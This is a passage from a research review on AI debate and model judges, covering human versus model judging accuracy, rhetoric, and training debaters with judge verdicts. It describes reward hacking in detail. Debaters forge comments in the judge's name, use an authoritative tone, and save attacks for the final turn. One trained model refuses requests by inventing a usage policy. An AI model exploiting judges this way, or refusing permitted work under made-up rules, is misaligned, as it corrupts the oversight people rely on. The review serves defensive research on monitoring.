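When models judged the COVID-19 debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B 70.7%, about the same as people. Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a human participant's background and beliefs and told it to judge as that person would. Its accuracy rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters knew whom they were addressing. It is unclear why playing a person should make a model more accurate, when half of the time that person doubted vaccines or masks. The result needs to be replicated before anyone bases a procedure on it.

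Giving GPT-4o a persona did not make its verdicts more like those of the people it was imitating, at least in debates. It agreed with the human judge in 66.1% of cases with a persona and 67.9% without one. If each had been right about 70% of the time and their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have agreed in 58% of cases, so they shared some mistakes but far from all.

Someone who has both kinds of judge can benefit from comparing their verdicts. The figures without personas imply that when a person and GPT-4o agreed, they were right about 79% of the time, and when they disagreed, each was right about half the time. A verdict that a person and a model agree on is therefore more reliable than either's verdict alone, and a disagreement is a good reason to ask someone else.

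Rahman and colleagues also ran debates about climate change, but only with model judges, so those debates can't show whether humans or models judge better. The models' accuracy was steadier in debates than in consultancies, where a consultant arguing for the wrong answer often lowered it sharply. About four-fifths of the climate claims were true, so a judge could have scored about 80% by calling every claim true.

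### Starting accuracy and induced beliefs

Carro and colleagues reached the conclusion least favourable to model judges, and their paper's title states it as a general rule. Of the 507 people in their October 2026 experiments, only 92 judged an ordinary debate and then answered the question it was about. Each person saw one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no hidden text or verified quotes.

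The questions were about developments in science and technology that most people know little about. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false statement was that the government had funded early research and then decided such flights were not viable. Someone who believes that no supersonic aircraft has ever flown will tend to choose the false statement. About half the participants began with a false general belief of this kind.

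Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but it raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debate group started 10 points below the consultancy group and finished 9 points above it, but with fewer than a hundred people in each group, that final difference has a margin of error of about 15 points. The improvement within the debate group is therefore better evidence than the comparison between the two groups.

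Models already knew much more about these subjects. Carro and colleagues tested them first without belief instructions, then with instructions to hold either a true or a false general belief. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate. The people in the last column held the false belief themselves, whereas the models were following instructions.

| Judge | All people, or models without instructions | People or models with a false belief |
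|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 13.1% → 8.1% |

Without instructions, every model in the table was more accurate before the debate than people were after it. A judge that starts at 93% can't gain 16 points, so its lack of improvement doesn't make it a worse judge than a person. If the aim is only to get these questions right, the models are a much better choice.

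The column on false beliefs looks like a fairer test, because people and models both started out mostly wrong. People improved by 24 points, more than any model, and two of the models got worse. But the models had instructions to answer sincerely from the assigned point of view and also to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model could interpret these instructions as contradictory. A model that kept the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

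The models also followed their assigned beliefs more closely than people followed their own. Before the debate, people's answers to the specific question matched their general belief 67% of the time, compared with 87% for the models. The debates therefore had to correct less firmly held beliefs in people than in the models. The human group had only 45 people, and their improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

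Even without any instructions, three small open models scored lower after the debates (48% to 63%) than before them (68% to 74%). Much of the loss came from position bias. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the right answer came first and 42% when it came second. These results are a good reason not to use small models to judge such debates.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. This would explain why model judges gained so much in the hidden-text debates, where they could only guess the answer beforehand. It also suggests that the October 2026 results provide little evidence about whether a model can judge a debate over an unfamiliar document.

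### Confidence and group discussion in the same experiments

People's confidence also helped predict whether their verdicts were right in these debates, though less well than with verified quotes. Across the groups that Carro and colleagues pooled, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75. Models' confidence was less informative. When people and models discussed debates together, the models' confidence stayed between 84 and 89 throughout, even for models with a false belief, which were right less than a third of the time.

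Pooling votes helped people here too. Afterwards, the researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three. With majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

It seems best to collect people's votes separately and add them up, because discussion made people more confident without making them more accurate. When people talked in a chat room for a few minutes after reading a debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In other rooms, one person talked with two models that argued for opposite answers, and the person's accuracy rose by only 3 points, which could easily be chance.

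### How far rhetoric sways people

People are not necessarily the safe choice as judges. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, participants chose the real culprit only about half the time. They earned a bonus for being right, but had just one practice round and no verified quotes. The wrong answer was also tempting, because the researchers had picked the innocent suspect whom readers of each mystery most often thought guilty.

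The researchers rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways: presenting a favourable claim early to frame what followed, adding words, using faulty logic, or adding technical and legal jargon. The 8.6-point shift in verdicts is a pooled estimate across all four techniques. The separate estimates ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so the study doesn't show which technique shifts verdicts most.

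Only 30% of people correctly identified the side with the rewritten arguments, and only 11% could name the technique. Those who identified the side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This suggests a warning might help, but people who notice rhetoric may also be more careful readers. Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so they did not test a warning.

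Another possible remedy is to ask a judge of hidden-text debates to name the quote that decided the case. Of the 242 people who explained their choice, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on things like motive or opportunity. Again, this is only a correlation, and some of the mysteries may have offered clearer physical evidence than others.

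The study used just four stories. The side with the right answer always spoke first in two of them and always spoke second in the other two, so the first speaker's large advantage may come partly from the stories themselves.

The study shows that arguments selected for their effect on models can also mislead people. A debater could practise on a model that is cheap to run, then use what it learned on a human judge. The study doesn't show that models would have resisted the rhetoric better than people did, because every rewritten debate had already changed at least one model's verdict.

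### Matching the judge to the case

These experiments differ too much for a single ranking, but they support some first choices:

| Case | First choice of judge | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A few important questions about a text the judge has not seen, with verified quotes | Three to five trained people, voting separately | Inattention and poor quotes from the honest debater |
| Thousands of such questions | A strong model, with people checking some of its verdicts | Overconfidence and repeated mistakes |
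| Factual questions that a model may already know | A strong model, tested first without a debate | A debate that makes it less accurate |
| Subjects on which people hold strong opinions | A person and a model from different starting points | Confident verdicts on both sides |
| Advice from a single model, with no opponent | Neither alone, if a second debater is possible | A judge that grows surer without becoming more accurate |

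The first row relies on a comparison with GPT-4-Turbo, which is now three years old. Nobody appears to have repeated it with a current model, and a better judge may well have closed the 12-point gap. A pilot in which people and the candidate model judge the same 50 or 100 debates would help show whether human verdicts are worth paying for. Khan's team selected and trained its human judges, so people recruited for a single debate probably won't reach 88%.

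When there are too many debates for people to judge them all, a model can judge every debate and pass the doubtful ones to people. Suppose it judges 1,000 debates in both orders and changes its answer in 200 of them. Having three people judge each of those 200, at nine minutes a verdict, would take 90 hours and cost about $1,600 at the $18 an hour that Liu and colleagues paid. Having three people judge all 1,000 would take 450 hours and cost $8,100.

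People should also judge a random sample of the other 800, because a model can give the wrong verdict with high confidence in both orders. A sample of 100 would take another 45 hours. If people disagreed with the model on 15 of them, the disagreement rate for all 800 would probably be between 8% and 22%. Someone would then have to read the source text to find out which verdicts were right.

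## Using the judge's verdicts to train debaters

Training debaters takes more verdicts than people could supply. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran 512 debates at every training step with a model as the judge, so the debaters learned whatever made that model rule in their favor.

A judge that is accurate on ordinary arguments can fail in training because the debaters' arguments change. Suppose a judge is right in 85% of debates, but one phrase nearly always persuades it. If debaters use the phrase in one argument out of a thousand, a test on 400 debates may contain it once or not at all, so it barely affects the judge's score. Training rewards debaters when the phrase wins, so they use it more and more, and the 85% figure no longer applies once most debates contain it.

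In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether one can predict which of a judge's weaknesses a model will exploit first. They planted 14 known tricks in a small model's training data, such as answering with just the words "Thought process:", then trained the model on maths problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward. For each trick, they multiplied how often the model used it before training with the judge by how often the judge accepted it. The model came to exploit the judge in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 it started with the trick with the highest product. The trick the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

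The judge's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of whether the model would exploit it. The model exploited the judge in all three runs on hard problems when that judge had scored 98%, but in only one of three when the judge had scored 93%. However, the only tricks that took hold within 300 steps were ones the researchers had planted, and the runs included no opponent who could object.

### Turning the verdict into a reward

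If the judge gives answer A a probability of *p*, the simplest reward is *p* for the debater defending A and 1 − *p* for the other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael used this reward in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Radhakrishnan used the difference between the judge's raw scores for the two answers, which equals log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). When *p* is 0.8, the debater defending A gets 1.39 and the other gets −1.39.

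Neither reward depends on which answer is right. The experimenter needs the right answers only to measure accuracy, so the method could in principle train debaters on questions that nobody has answered.

A debate contains several speeches, so the reward has to be divided among them. Arnesen and colleagues had one debater write two versions of its opening speech, then continued the debate from each, again with two versions of the next speech. The judge scored the four debates that resulted. Suppose it gave the debater's answer probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 after the first opening, and 0.4 and 0.2 after the second. The openings then score 0.6 and 0.3. Training pushes the model to prefer the first opening with this probability:

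1 ÷ (1 + e^(−7 × (0.6 − 0.3))) ≈ 0.89

The 7 sets how strongly the model should respond to a difference in score. The training method is a variant of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

The method needs a judge whose probabilities are well calibrated. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident, and it agreed with 72% of consultants even before they were trained to persuade it. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on the human verdicts from Michael's and Khan's studies.

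### Training on hidden texts

Radhakrishnan trained a version of Claude 2 on 1,586 QuALITY questions and tested it on another 500. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's, because earlier models had failed to engage with each other. Reinforcement learning and choosing the best of several arguments each made the debaters more persuasive, and using both helped more than using either alone. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version had written them, and the trained debaters generally seemed to find better evidence.

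This did not clearly help the judge. Its accuracy showed no strong relation to the debaters' Elo ratings. What did help was training the judge at the same time, on the right answers:

| Training step | Judge with debate | Judge without text or debate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

A judge given the same training without the debates did not improve, so the judge that saw them had probably learned to weigh arguments rather than just to guess better. That judge also did much worse when one debater was considerably stronger than the other, which is a reason to train debaters through self-play, where one model argues both sides and neither side falls behind.

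Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters made a fixed judge more accurate. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model than the judge. The model first imitated existing debates, then trained on its own debates, which covered 1,252 questions. Its estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy on new questions rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants also learned to persuade the judge more often, raising their win rate from 36% to 50%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

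Radhakrishnan may have missed a gain of this size, since a single accuracy figure from 500 questions has a margin of error of nearly 4 points. The studies also used different models, judges and numbers of speeches, any of which could explain why their results differ.

The table shows the judge's average accuracy over all the versions of the debaters and consultants.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
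|---|---|
| One consultancy | 68% |
| Two opposing consultancies, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| Two opposing consultancies, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point difference in accuracy between a single consultancy and debate come from the judge reading both sides together. Judges were also as accurate after one speech from each side as after two, so rebuttals seem to have contributed little. The opponent may have mattered more during training, because a baseless claim receives a lower reward when the judge can compare it with a well-supported claim.

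The changes in what the models wrote fit this explanation. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words than at the start. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, although this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quotes in their second speech were repeats. The debaters' extra quotes alone may explain the judge's improvement, since they showed the judge more of the story. That would still be useful, but it would not mean the debaters had learned to argue better.

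Judges of debates did better with more skilled debaters on both hard and easy questions. Arnesen and colleagues counted a question as hard if the debater, before self-play, would have picked the wrong answer itself. The judges were right on 65.7% of the hard questions.

To test whether the models had just learned their own judge's quirks, the researchers also had GPT-4o judge them without fine-tuning. The win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. So the debaters had learned to persuade models more generally, while the consultants' gains depended more on the judge they had trained with. But both judges came from OpenAI and could share weaknesses. The rise in accuracy, rather than this correlation, suggests that the debaters' new habits were helpful and not just widely persuasive.

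Reedi and colleagues selected instructions for debaters instead of training the models. They started with 35 sets of instructions in seven styles, including rational argument, appeals to authority and deception. In most styles, they discarded the lowest-rated half in each of 20 generations and had a model write variations on the rest. Selecting for persuasion made the gap between training and test accuracy up to 13.94% smaller than selecting for the judge's accuracy did, with test accuracy at least as good. This is plausible because the training sets were small, with at most 100 questions, and selecting for persuasion cannot overfit to the right answers, which it never uses.

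In the same study, rational instructions led for most of the 20 generations of the run the researchers describe in detail, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. Two generations are too few to establish a trend, but a longer run might have gone on to reward deception, and a short experiment can end before judge hacking develops.

### Judge hacking on maths problems

In their August 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues trained a more capable model for longer, on problems similar to those in a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. The judge could see everything and there was no quote check, so the results bear only indirectly on verified evidence. But they show what a capable model learns when it trains against a weaker judge that stays fixed.

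The trained model was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the model's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of votes against the solution. A third version rewarded correct final answers directly, to show what training could achieve with a perfect judge.

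| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy of the model's solutions |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, or 2.1 of 4.7 points. This figure is based on how well a model solves problems after training, so it is not comparable with the 62% that GPT-4-Turbo recovered on QuALITY, which was based on how often a judge was right about a hidden text.

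With a critic, the model's accuracy stayed close to its peak as training continued, which matters more than the gain of 2 points. With the judge alone, accuracy fell from its peak while rewards kept rising. Someone without the right answers could not tell when to stop training, so a method that stays near its best accuracy is much safer. However, debate training used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so some of the stability may come from smaller updates.

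Without a critic, the model learned to win votes for wrong answers by using an authoritative tone, taking mathematical shortcuts, declaring problems flawed, and inserting comments in the judge's or the critic's name. About 90% of solutions contained these false comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

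When quotes are checked, a debater might similarly learn to type the "verified" tag itself. The program should therefore delete any such tags from an argument before adding its own, and reject arguments that contain a message from the judge.

Adding a critic does not remove the incentive to hack the judge, because the critic has the same incentive. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues consider this the likely default for debate training. They solved it by penalising critics that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The critic then mostly pointed out real gaps in the solution or quibbled about the wording of the problem. The limits also left it less room to explain a subtle error.

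Asking the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. The researchers told one critic to confirm correct solutions and another to make the strongest case against every solution, but after training both behaved alike because they had the same reward. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. It improved only slowly, although a critic trained to classify the solutions itself learned to do so. Convincing this judge was evidently harder than recognizing which solutions were correct.

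Wells and colleagues had less success controlling the critic. They trained Qwen3-30B to solve and criticise competition problems, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The solutions became more accurate, reaching a level between those the model achieved with the judge alone and with rewards for correct answers. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

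The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer debates, it first agreed that the solution was correct and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The same behaviour appeared more slowly when Qwen3-30B was also the judge. Each version had only one run, so the exact curves could change in a repeat.

The solutions improved even though the verdicts got worse, probably because the training method compares several solutions to the same problem. Even if a judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, the right ones still earn more than average. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

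This offers little reassurance about hidden-text debates. A developer who wants a better problem solver can discard the judge after training, but someone who runs a debate about a document usually wants the verdict itself. In the usual hidden-text format, however, both sides already write their final statements at the same time, which is one of the remedies Wells and colleagues suggest. This prevents either side from saving an attack for when the other cannot answer.

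It is unclear how much the critic needs to learn. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than no critic. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, reached a different conclusion by selecting from many samples instead of training. When they selected the programming solutions that the judge rated highest, accuracy fell. Adding a critic prevented the drop, but also selecting the critic's most effective objections brought no clear further gain. Their main tests used only 28 questions. Selection can also find only behaviour that a model already shows, so a solver that learns new tricks over thousands of training steps may well need a critic that learns too.

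A better judge helps but does not solve the problem. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths problems using only a judge's verdicts. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the judge's acceptance of the smallest model's answers rose from 57% to 91%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. Wang's models mostly fooled the judge with fluent but wrong solutions, which a better judge can catch more often. Lyu and colleagues' models used odd phrases that a judge might accept even if it judges normal answers well. A candidate judge therefore needs to be tested on both fluent wrong solutions and odd phrases.

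### What to monitor during training

Some testing can happen before training starts. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 sample answers to measure how often their model used each trick, about 5% as many as it wrote in one training run. The same calculation could rank debaters' bad habits, such as repeating a quote or claiming that the judge already agrees. A habit that appears in 2% of arguments and wins 70% of the time deserves more attention than one that appears in 0.1% and wins 95%, because training will reward it about 15 times as often.

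When one model argues both sides, its average reward during training can't reveal a problem, because the two sides' rewards, *p* and 1 − *p*, always average one half, whether the judge is right or wrong. To find out whether the debaters are changing, the experimenter can have the current version argue against earlier ones, as Kenton and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues did. When the current version wins more often, the debaters are probably learning something useful if the judge's accuracy is also rising, and probably exploiting the judge's weaknesses if accuracy is falling.

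Measuring accuracy requires a labelled sample, a set of questions with known answers that the debaters never train on. Each check needs new debates, because old transcripts do not contain the debaters' latest tricks. With 400 questions in each sample and an accuracy of about 76%, a comparison between two separate samples has a margin of error of about 6 points, which could hide a gain or loss as large as the 4 points Arnesen and colleagues found. Using the same questions at every check reduces the margin.

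The sample should not also be used to adjust the judge's instructions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers adjusted a judge's instructions until it agreed with people on 80% of a set of 15 software directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, it agreed with them on 51.9%.

Accuracy can stay level for a while as debaters add irrelevant quotes, so the quotes need a separate check. A program can track repeated quotes and how much of the story the judge has seen, while a person or model with access to the story could rate the relevance of the quotes in perhaps 50 debates at each check. If debaters quote twice as much but the share of relevant quotes falls from 80% to 50%, the judge gets somewhat more evidence and much more padding. The relevance ratings should not be part of the reward, or the debaters will learn to exploit the rater as well.

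Checking verdicts against a second judge requires no labels, so it can cover many more debates. If the two judges increasingly disagree, the debaters have probably found a weakness in the one they train with, but agreement is much less informative. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with a small judge that reasoned before scoring, and the trained model also got high scores from the much larger gpt-oss-120b. It had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and declare the refusal appropriate. A shared weakness is unsurprising because the small judge had trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and scores. But the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which rated the model's creative writing above Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

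The best second judge for a hidden-text debate is one that can read the text, because it can see what a selective quote leaves out, unlike a judge that reads only the transcript. Having it read every story during training would be slow and expensive, but using it on a few hundred debates per check should be affordable. When the two judges disagree, a person can look up the passage and decide which was wrong.

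If accuracy falls, the simplest response is to go back to the last version of the debaters that passed the checks. Training them further with the same judge will probably produce the same trick again, so the judge or the rules have to change first. A word limit or a filter is enough to stop a trick that a program can recognise. For subtler tricks, the judge could train on recent debates with known answers, as Radhakrishnan's did, so that it has already seen the debaters' latest methods.
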